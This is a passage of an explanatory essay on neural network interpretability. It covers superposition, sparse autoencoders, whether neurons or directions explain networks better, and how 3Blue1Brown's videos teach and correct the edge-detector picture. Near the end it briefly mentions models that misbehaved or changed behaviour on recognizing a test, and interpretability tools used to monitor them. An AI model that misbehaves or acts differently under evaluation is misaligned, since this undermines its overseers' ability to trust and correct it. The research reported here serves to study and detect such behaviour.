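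Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the feature directions instead of the neurons, because a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic. They require the directions to overlap and a readout to recover each feature to within a stated error. Whether features count as superposed therefore depends on which readouts are allowed. For the two features on one neuron, a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variation in either.

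The blobs in Sanderson's digit network may well be part of a distributed code, but that code is not necessarily superposed. Nobody has shown that the sixteen neurons in the network's first hidden layer store more than sixteen features.

### Evidence from real networks

The toy networks prove that superposition can happen. It is much harder to establish whether large networks rely on it, because the researchers chose the toy networks' features, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs or text.

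Elhage and colleagues' main evidence for superposition is that polysemantic neurons behave as the theory predicts. In both toy and real networks, polysemantic neurons appear in the same layers as neurons that respond to a single feature. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In language models, neurons in the first fully connected layer are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer may distinguish different uses of the same word, such as "die" in English and in German, and each such use is rare.

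The link to rarity is the most useful of these observations because a rotated code would also produce mixed neurons, but there would be no reason to expect more of them where features are rarer. However, researchers judged the trend in InceptionV1 largely by eye, and nobody measured how rare the features were.

Another argument for superposition is that models have a lot to store. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably appear far less than once in a million word fragments. If a model has a feature for each such person, and for every other rare thing it knows about, the features could easily outnumber the neurons. This makes superposition plausible, but the argument depends on each piece of knowledge having its own feature.

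A 2018 study by Arora and colleagues, cited by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, also gives direct evidence that one list of numbers can mix several meanings. In it, the list for the word "tie" was close to a sum of simpler parts, the largest of which related to clothing and to competition records. This supports the idea that features are directions. By itself, it is weaker evidence for superposition, because a code in which features don't overlap can also add them together.

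Sparse autoencoders, which search for such directions, have found many that are easier to name than neurons, and changing some of them changes what the model does. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones, so a good score doesn't show that the method found the network's own features.

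In the toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are small input changes designed to cause errors, more than tripled as superposition formed. When features overlap, many tiny changes to unrelated features can add up to a large false signal. The theory therefore predicts that training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition, and in the toy networks it did. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this prediction more widely by estimating how many neurons a layer would need to carry its observed features without interference. Such training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy. The prediction therefore doesn't hold in general, though this doesn't refute superposition itself. The estimate also depends on a sparse autoencoder having found the right features.

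The most basic gap is that "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and settled on a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. A different definition changes the number of features, and with it whether they outnumber the neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also cite recent findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

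### How much a layer could hold

Ivanitskiy and colleagues recently studied when the toy model's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), picks out exactly the active features, if each feature is either fully on or fully off. With n features in m neurons, well-spread directions and a random set of active features, the formula almost always succeeds with up to roughly m/log n features active at once. It is guaranteed to work for every combination only when far fewer are active, about √m even for the best-spread directions they studied. For a million features in 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, that is about 700 active features in the random case and 100 in the worst case. The weights and biases that satisfy these theorems resemble those of trained toy networks, which suggests that training finds something close to a sensible solution.

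The exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions is therefore a poor guide to how many features a layer can use. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features means more are active at once, which increases interference. Elhage and colleagues derive a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering lists that are mostly zeros from few measurements. Under this limit, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, with about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per neuron. Ignoring constants again, that is about 20 features per neuron if each is active one time in a hundred, and about 145 if each is active one time in a thousand.

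Superposition is not inevitable. A penalty on hidden activations removed it from the toy networks but raised their loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise attributes superposition to architectures that permit it, rather than to neural networks in general.

Finally, a layer has to compute with the features it stores. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute many simple true-or-false functions at once. For certain families of these functions, a network that can compute any of them needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers. Storage limits can therefore overstate how many features a real network could build from earlier ones, which is the process claim 3 is about.

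## Whether neurons or directions explain a network better

Claim 1, that each neuron stands for one nameable thing, is false of many neurons in trained networks, but it might still hold for some other unit. A network may store its features as directions, which overlap when there are more features than neurons. If so, someone who found those directions could name them instead of the neurons. Since 2023, many researchers studying language models have used sparse autoencoders to look for them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups argued in response that the field had given up on neurons too early.

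### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on recorded activations from one layer of the network they want to understand. It has to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a dictionary of directions, which it learns at the same time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + c)
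x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in this particular input. W, c, b and the directions are all learned. Training minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active dictionary entry. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could give each neuron its own entry and copy the activations perfectly, and we would learn nothing from it. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

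The sparsity penalty introduces error even in the simplest case. Suppose the activations lie exactly along one direction, with strength s. The autoencoder then minimizes (s − f)² + λf, where f is its estimate of s, and the best value is f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and the autoencoder drops anything weaker than 0.1. Whoever chooses λ therefore decides how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

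The training uses no labels and no information about what later layers do with the activations. So if a direction affects the network's output in a way that fits its name, that effect is independent evidence for the name.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a very small language model with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion lists of activations, and studied one with 4,096 directions in detail.

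One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the model's training text but 81 percent of the text on which this feature is active, and 98 percent where it is strongly active. The feature is hard to find by examining individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

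The researchers chose this feature because it was easy to check. To see whether typical features were as clear, one researcher scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range from weak to strong activation, because many neurons look clear only when strongly active. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't even guess what the unit represented. That gap is large, but the scores come from one person who worked on the project. The gap was smaller in an automatic test, in which Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each unit and guessed which words the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance is 50 percent.

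Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model with clear neurons by forcing most neurons to be inactive at any moment, but the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain this with a network that has one on-off neuron and receives four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is active only for context A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the network always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing meanings therefore lowers the loss in this example, even though nothing is in superposition.

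In 2024, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found some of its missing curve detectors, along with clearer components of some polysemantic neurons. People can read a meaning into almost any set of images, but the search for curve detectors is a useful check because researchers already knew from the existing neurons where the gaps were and what kind of feature to expect.

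### Random networks and split features

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. One of their examples is a 2025 experiment in which sparse autoencoders got similar scores on trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and on transformers with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so those scores can't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

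This could happen in at least two ways. The text is full of sparse patterns, such as particular words and topics, and random weights may pass them on. Or the random weights may create sparse-looking structure of their own.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their model's weights. Many features in the resulting dictionary responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So a careful reader can sometimes see a difference that an average score misses. They also found that features of the trained model had sensible effects on its output, which the text alone can't explain. The control therefore weakens claims about whole dictionaries more than claims about individual features tested in this way.

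Another problem is that the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A smaller dictionary has to merge many of these. If features were the network's natural parts, one would hope that the list would stop changing at some dictionary size.

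The sparsity penalty can also cause absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. Suppose a layer represents Arabic script and the Arabic prefix "al-" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary with an item for each direction needs both to describe the prefix, for a penalty of 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The general Arabic item then stays inactive on "al-". Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern in their Arabic feature, which was inactive on five examples of the prefix while another feature was active in exactly those places. Anyone relying on the label "Arabic script" would wrongly conclude that the text there wasn't Arabic.

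### What the dictionary leaves out

Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With 4,096 features, the loss rose 21 percent as much as it does when the layer's activations are all set to zero, so the features recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent.

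These percentages make the results look better than they are, because they use a very weak baseline, removing a whole layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, instead converted the damage into an equivalent reduction in the computing power used in training. Putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit would take autoencoders at several layers, which could do still more damage. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but said the conversion is rough because the right training curve is hard to find.

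By 2025, Nanda's team had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and then changed its approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Lewis Smith, Nanda and six others, describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems whose solutions the team can test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to change how a Claude model behaved when it recognized a test. Adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods.

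This is a judgement about usefulness, and it doesn't show that directions are the wrong unit. The simple method in Nanda's example also uses a direction, but researchers choose it for a particular purpose instead of taking it from an unlabelled dictionary.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether the dictionary was needed. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

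They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed all the others at their average activations. If m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, the test is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else alone, which should destroy the preference.

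About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the outputs of an MLP layer, where another set of weights had already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. There is reason to expect training to line up features with neurons before this mixing, but not after it. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution removed the remaining difference in size between neuron and autoencoder circuits.

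Verb agreement, however, is a favourable case for explaining a network by its neurons. Almost every sentence depends on grammatical number, and in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, common features were the most likely to have their own neurons.

Arora and colleagues also tested rarer knowledge, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

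This is strong evidence that some neurons have clear roles. We learn less from it about the 234 neurons that weren't among the 23, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections than neurons, and for verb agreement, their best method needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent.

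### Goodfire's argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped find InceptionV1's curve detectors and publish the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, the car feature seemed to spread over dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now calls that interpretation a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination.

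In the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy later layers to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. If that result holds up, it is a serious problem for the argument that networks mix unrelated concepts because they lack room. It doesn't affect Gorton's result, which concerns early layers and comes from the original network.

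Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but it doesn't give the neuron one meaning in the sense of claim 1. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

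Estimates of how many neurons have a single job depend heavily on how one counts. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, whose neurons can have positive or negative activations, Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole." Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for something unrelated would count as two clean poles. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

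The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one role in the network's circuits, or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are truly polysemantic.

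They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is easier than it sounds, because a rough description such as "Colorado" could separate a page about Denver from most random pages even if it missed much of what the neuron does. For a harder test, they used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word, then replaced the real values in the network with the simulated ones. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

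It is less clear whether the sparsity result applies to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. As Google's Gemma 3 models grow from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons they need for each piece of text falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and explaining a single prediction involves more neurons. The 92.2 percent figure also left out a block of neurons that is always active in Goodfire's model. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent.

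Average loss on ordinary text can also hide failures in rare situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that an original purpose of this research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. An activation that hardly matters on average could still matter in those cases.

### Naming a neuron by what it does

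Claim 1, as worded, is about what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the running total that the layers share. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two inputs have little in common.

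In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making the model state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, so facts are distributed, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. This supports part of claim 1 if a neuron's name refers to what it contributes rather than what it detects. The John neuron still fails as a detector, because its activation doesn't show whether the text is about software or scripture.

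In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

### Why these results can all be right

People find directions easier to understand than neurons in image networks. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments in which 481 participants looked at the images that most activate a neuron or direction, then had to recognize the same pattern in new images. Directions from learned dictionaries were consistently clearer than neurons in two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 only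 when the researchers compared dictionary directions rather than neurons. Since the experiments used images that produce the strongest activations, they provide little evidence about weaker ones.

This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. In the earlier example, a layer stores stripes and red across two neurons. For a task that depends only on stripes, a circuit of those two neurons is very small and perfectly faithful, but both neurons also respond to red. The stripes direction does the same job and is easy to name. A small circuit can therefore consist of neurons that nobody can interpret, and replacing them with interpretable directions need not make it much smaller.

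| Study | Network | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Language model with 512 neurons | How well a rater could describe each unit | Directions clearer |
| Colin and colleagues | Two image networks | Whether people recognized a common pattern | Directions clearer |
| Arora and colleagues | Language model with about 459,000 neurons | How many units reproduce one behaviour | About equal |
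| Tigges and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts language model | How many activations matter, and whether descriptions predict them | Few matter, and descriptions predict strong ones well |

The networks also differ in size. A model with only 512 neurons for all kinds of text has much less room to give each concept its own neuron than a model with hundreds of thousands. Bricken and colleagues' median score of 0 may therefore not apply to a large modern model, and Goodfire's figures may not apply to a small one. For a direct comparison, raters with no stake in the answer would score neurons and directions from the same large model, over the full range of activations.

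Describing everything a network does is harder than finding readable units or explaining small circuits, and neither neurons nor directions are enough to do it. A dictionary of directions doesn't fully reconstruct a layer's activations, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. Neurons leave no such error because together they make up the whole layer, but listing all their activations only restates the computation. Explaining it would also require accurate descriptions of the weak activations and of the connections between neurons.

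For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could improve AI safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internals, and Anthropic wants to know why its models have sometimes misbehaved. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have progressed faster than complete explanations. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

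## Teaching the picture and then correcting it

Sanderson teaches the layered picture in one 3Blue1Brown video and corrects it in the next. In the first, he explains for about six minutes why a network has layers and how a neuron could detect an edge. The second video is 21 minutes long and mostly about gradient descent. The correction begins just after minute 14 and takes about two and a half minutes. The written course puts the correction in a separate chapter. Its chapter on gradient descent repeats the hope that the layers will detect edges and loops, and does not correct it.

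Sanderson expects viewers to ask why he introduced the network in terms of edge detection when the trained network turned out not to detect edges. In 3Blue1Brown's chapter on the trained network, he answers that this is "not meant to be an end goal, but instead a starting point". He says the network is technology from the 1980s and 1990s that people need to understand before they can understand newer designs. This is a good reason to teach the small network first, but it doesn't do much to explain why he introduced it with edges and loops.

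### Three reasons to teach it first

His first lesson suggests a better defence of teaching the picture. Near the start of the 3Blue1Brown video, he says he wants viewers to feel that the network's structure is motivated. The picture gives them a reason for the layers, gives the weights a meaning, and sets up a surprise. In the written lesson, he argues that when a network works for unexpected reasons, studying its weights is a good way to challenge one's assumptions.

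The picture explains why somemight stack layers, but not why this network needs two hidden ones. Nielsen's network, with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, classifies 95.4 percent of the test digits correctly, close to Sanderson's 96 percent. Sanderson's second hidden layer adds only 272 of his network's 13,002 parameters, and training the network without it would show how much it helps. The argument for layers works better for convolutional networks trained on photographs, where edges, curves and heads do appear in that order in successive layers.

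The claim about weights is sound. A viewer who understands why negative weights around a stroke stop a solid block of ink from activating the neuron can read any weight grid, including a blobby one. But a viewer could learn the same arithmetic from a template for a whole 0, and could learn it from either example without believing that training produces edge detectors.

The surprise depends on the viewer having made a prediction and then seeing it fail. Two learners have described how this went for them.

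### What two learners found

Agarwal, who wrote *WTH does a neural network even learn?*, first read about the idea in Nielsen's textbook. Agarwal took Nielsen's phrase "for the sake of argument" to mean that the network might use different pieces, but that they would still be edges, lines or loops, since nothing else seemed possible. Agarwal gave up this belief after working out that loop detectors would need too many neurons, but did not know what the network did instead until Sanderson's second video showed the weight grids.

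Agarwal then trained a network with 30 hidden neurons and tried to build digits by combining its grids. Two of the three grids that counted most towards a 0 had something like a ring of positive weights around negative ones. The third was impossible to describe, and the grids for 1 made no sense. The output for 8 had mostly negative weights, so the network seemed to recognize an 8 largely by what was missing. Agarwal says the analogy with human vision made networks easier to understand but can also create an "illusion of knowledge".

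This supports the argument from surprise, since the correction led Agarwal to investigate. It also shows that even a clear caveat like Nielsen's can fail, because Agarwal still came away believing in edges and loops.

In *Looking for the Number 4 Inside the Black Box*, the pseudonymous blogger Determined Quokka describes running the code from a lecture in July 2025. The lecturer had said that the first layer would focus on small groups of pixels to find lines and edges. The network distinguished zeros from ones almost perfectly, but even its most focused neuron wasn't very focused. Determined Quokka assumed that shrinking the example for teaching had broken the network, rather than doubting the lecturer's picture, and only much later learned that it applied to a different architecture.

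Determined Quokka then trained a larger network on all ten digits, with dropout, which reached about 98 percent accuracy on images held back from training. This time one neuron did focus on a small area, while others focused on several areas far apart. One neuron's grid looked like a detector for 4, but the output for 4 relied more on a different neuron.

Both learners were curious enough to write code and publish what they found. Most people who watch a lecture don't do that, so these reports can't show how often viewers keep believing the false version.

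### People who never reach the correction

The main argument against Sanderson's order is that many people may see only the first half. The first 3Blue1Brown video had about 22.5 million views by spring 2026. Sanderson warns less than three minutes in that the network will fall short of some hopes people might have for it, but Agarwal's experience with Nielsen suggests that a learner can hear such a warning and still keep the picture.

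Other teaching material presents the picture with less warning. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026; preface dated 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives face recognition as an example. The first hidden layer "may encode edges", the second layer simple structures of edges, the third noses or eyes, and the fourth a face. Plaat adds that the learned concepts can look counterintuitive. However, the example comes before the book introduces convolutional networks, so a reader could easily apply it to fully connected ones, as Determined Quokka did.

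An interactive online demo makes the stronger claim about a type of network for which it usually fails. It trains a fully connected network to recognize digits and displays the weights of the 128 neurons in the first hidden layer as grids. According to the captions, visitors will see noise sharpen into edges, curves and strokes as each neuron comes to detect one specific feature. Visitors can at least compare this description with the grids on the same screen.

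### The videos in AI safety courses

Introductory AI safety courses often recommend the series, usually as optional preparation. The examples below are a BASIS policy fellowship, an unnamed group's *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), MIT AI Alignment's reading group (MAIA, *Week 0*), and programmes from the Brown AI Safety Team (BAIST, 2024) and AI Safety UCI.

| Course | What it sets | Includes the correction? | What comes next |
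|---|---|---|---|
| BASIS | First 12.5 minutes of the first video | No | AI and national security, then catastrophic risks |
| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | First three videos | Yes | Flawed rewards and deception, with circuits and superposition in week 4 |
| MAIA | Chapters 1 to 6 | Yes | The main course, with interpretability in week 6 |
| BAIST | All except chapter 7 | Yes | Current trends and the case for AI safety |
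| AI Safety UCI | All except chapter 7 | Yes | Current trends and the case for AI safety |

BASIS's cut is the most unfortunate, because its fellows see the whole layered picture and the edge example but stop before the correction. A course can save time and still include the correction. Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets*, which isn't a safety course, has students stop the second video at 16:35, just after Sanderson finishes the correction and his defence.

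The spring 2025 curriculum has the best sequence for this subject. Its students see the correction, then read about InceptionV1's curve detectors, the toy networks with superposition, and Anthropic's first large dictionary of directions. In MAIA's *Week 6*, the papers on superposition and dictionaries are only further reading, and the week focuses on newer methods for inspecting language models and whether these methods could reveal deception.

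Three of the courses leave out chapter 7, which, judging by the numbers in the video titles, is 3Blue1Brown's *How might LLMs store facts* (August 2024). In it, Sanderson again teaches a tidy picture and then corrects it. He imagines a neuron that adds a signal of 1 for the first name Michael, a signal of 1 for the surname Jordan, and a bias of −1. The full name gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and either name alone gives 0. When the neuron is active, it adds a direction that stands for basketball. About five minutes before the end, Sanderson says that single neurons very rarely represent one clean feature like this, and introduces superposition.

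That lesson also contains an error. To show how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space, Sanderson describes 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, with every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart. The Welch–Rankin bound from the section on superposition rules this out. At 89 degrees the overlap is 0.0175, and for m = 100 the bound allows at most 103 directions with overlaps that small. With 10,000 directions, some pair must be at least 5.7 degrees from perpendicular. The number of directions does grow exponentially with dimension, as he says, but with a tolerance of one degree, the growth becomes useful only in far more than 100 dimensions.

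### Research on refuting misconceptions

Educational psychologists have tested a similar method with written texts. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 294 effect sizes from 76 studies. Refutation texts had a consistent, statistically significant advantage over other texts, and none of the 26 other factors examined made the advantage larger or smaller. The benefit can last at least two weeks. Readers' surprise seems to explain part of the benefit, which fits the case for letting learners see a prediction fail.

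This research supports Sanderson's approach only indirectly. Refutation helps people who already hold a misconception, and some of his viewers will have met the layered picture elsewhere. But others learn it from him, and the research gives no reason to teach them a false account and then refute it. A refutation text also puts the error and the correction together, whereas Sanderson's first two videos separate them.

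Nobody seems to have tested any of this in teaching neural networks. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to see the picture and the weight grids in one lesson, to see them in separate lessons, or to see only the grids. Two weeks later, they could ask all the beginners what the first hidden layer of a digit network detects. Until someone runs this trial, the safest choice is to show the grids in the same lesson as the picture.

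### Three checks on a digit network

Sanderson ends the correction in the second 3Blue1Brown video by asking viewers to think about how they would change the network to pick up edges better. Learners can also test the picture themselves with the checks below, which assume a network like his.

A reader can save the weights into the first hidden layer before training, then draw them as 28 by 28 pictures before and after. The trained weights should show loose blobs and speckle, with few or no thin strokes that have negative weights on both sides. The reader can also draw the difference between the two sets. It should be exactly zero at the 65 pixels that are blank in every MNIST image, provided that blank pixels have the value 0 and training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. Many programs shift the pixel values so that their average is zero, which makes blank pixels nonzero and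 invalidates this second check.

The online demo in 3Blue1Brown's chapter on the trained network offers a version without code. Sanderson suggests drawing a 3 and slowly extending it into an 8, while watching which neurons in the first hidden layer change as the answer changes. Clicking one of these neurons displays its grid, so the learner can see which weights the new ink has landed on.

**Shuffling the pixels and retraining** should leave accuracy about the same, because a fully connected network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. The exercise applies one random rearrangement of the 784 pixels to every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. With 10,000 test images, chance alone makes an accuracy of 96 percent uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points, and different random starts add more variation, so the comparison needs several networks of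 each kind. For an exact comparison, the new network can start with the first network's initial weights, shuffled in the same way, and train on the images in the same order. The two networks should then give the same outputs, apart from rounding errors.

Two mistakes can make the check appear to fail. One is shuffling each image differently, which destroys the digits. The other is testing the old network on shuffled images without retraining it, which should reduce its accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. A convolutional network is a useful contrast because it should do worse on shuffled digits even after retraining.

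**Neurons can be removed one at a time** by replacing a first-hidden-layer neuron's activation with its average over the training images, measuring the accuracy for each digit, and restoring the neuron before going on to the next. The average is a better replacement than zero because a sigmoid neuron may be active most of the time. If its average activation is 0.8 and its weight into a later neuron is 3, setting it to zero lowers the later neuron's sum by 2.4 on average, which can cause errors unrelated to lost information.

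Most removals will probably reduce accuracy unevenly across several digits instead of wiping it out for one. This result alone doesn't rule out edge detectors, because different digits share edges. The check is more useful for testing a name someone gave a neuron after looking at its grid. If a neuron looks like a detector for 4, removing it should reduce accuracy on 4s more than on other digits, and Determined Quokka's example suggests that it may not.

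Removing neurons from a trained network should usually lower accuracy more than training with fewer neurons from the start, because the remaining neurons get no chance to adjust. In Agarwal's tests, training with four hidden neurons instead of five lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, but with two, accuracy was 22.8 percent.
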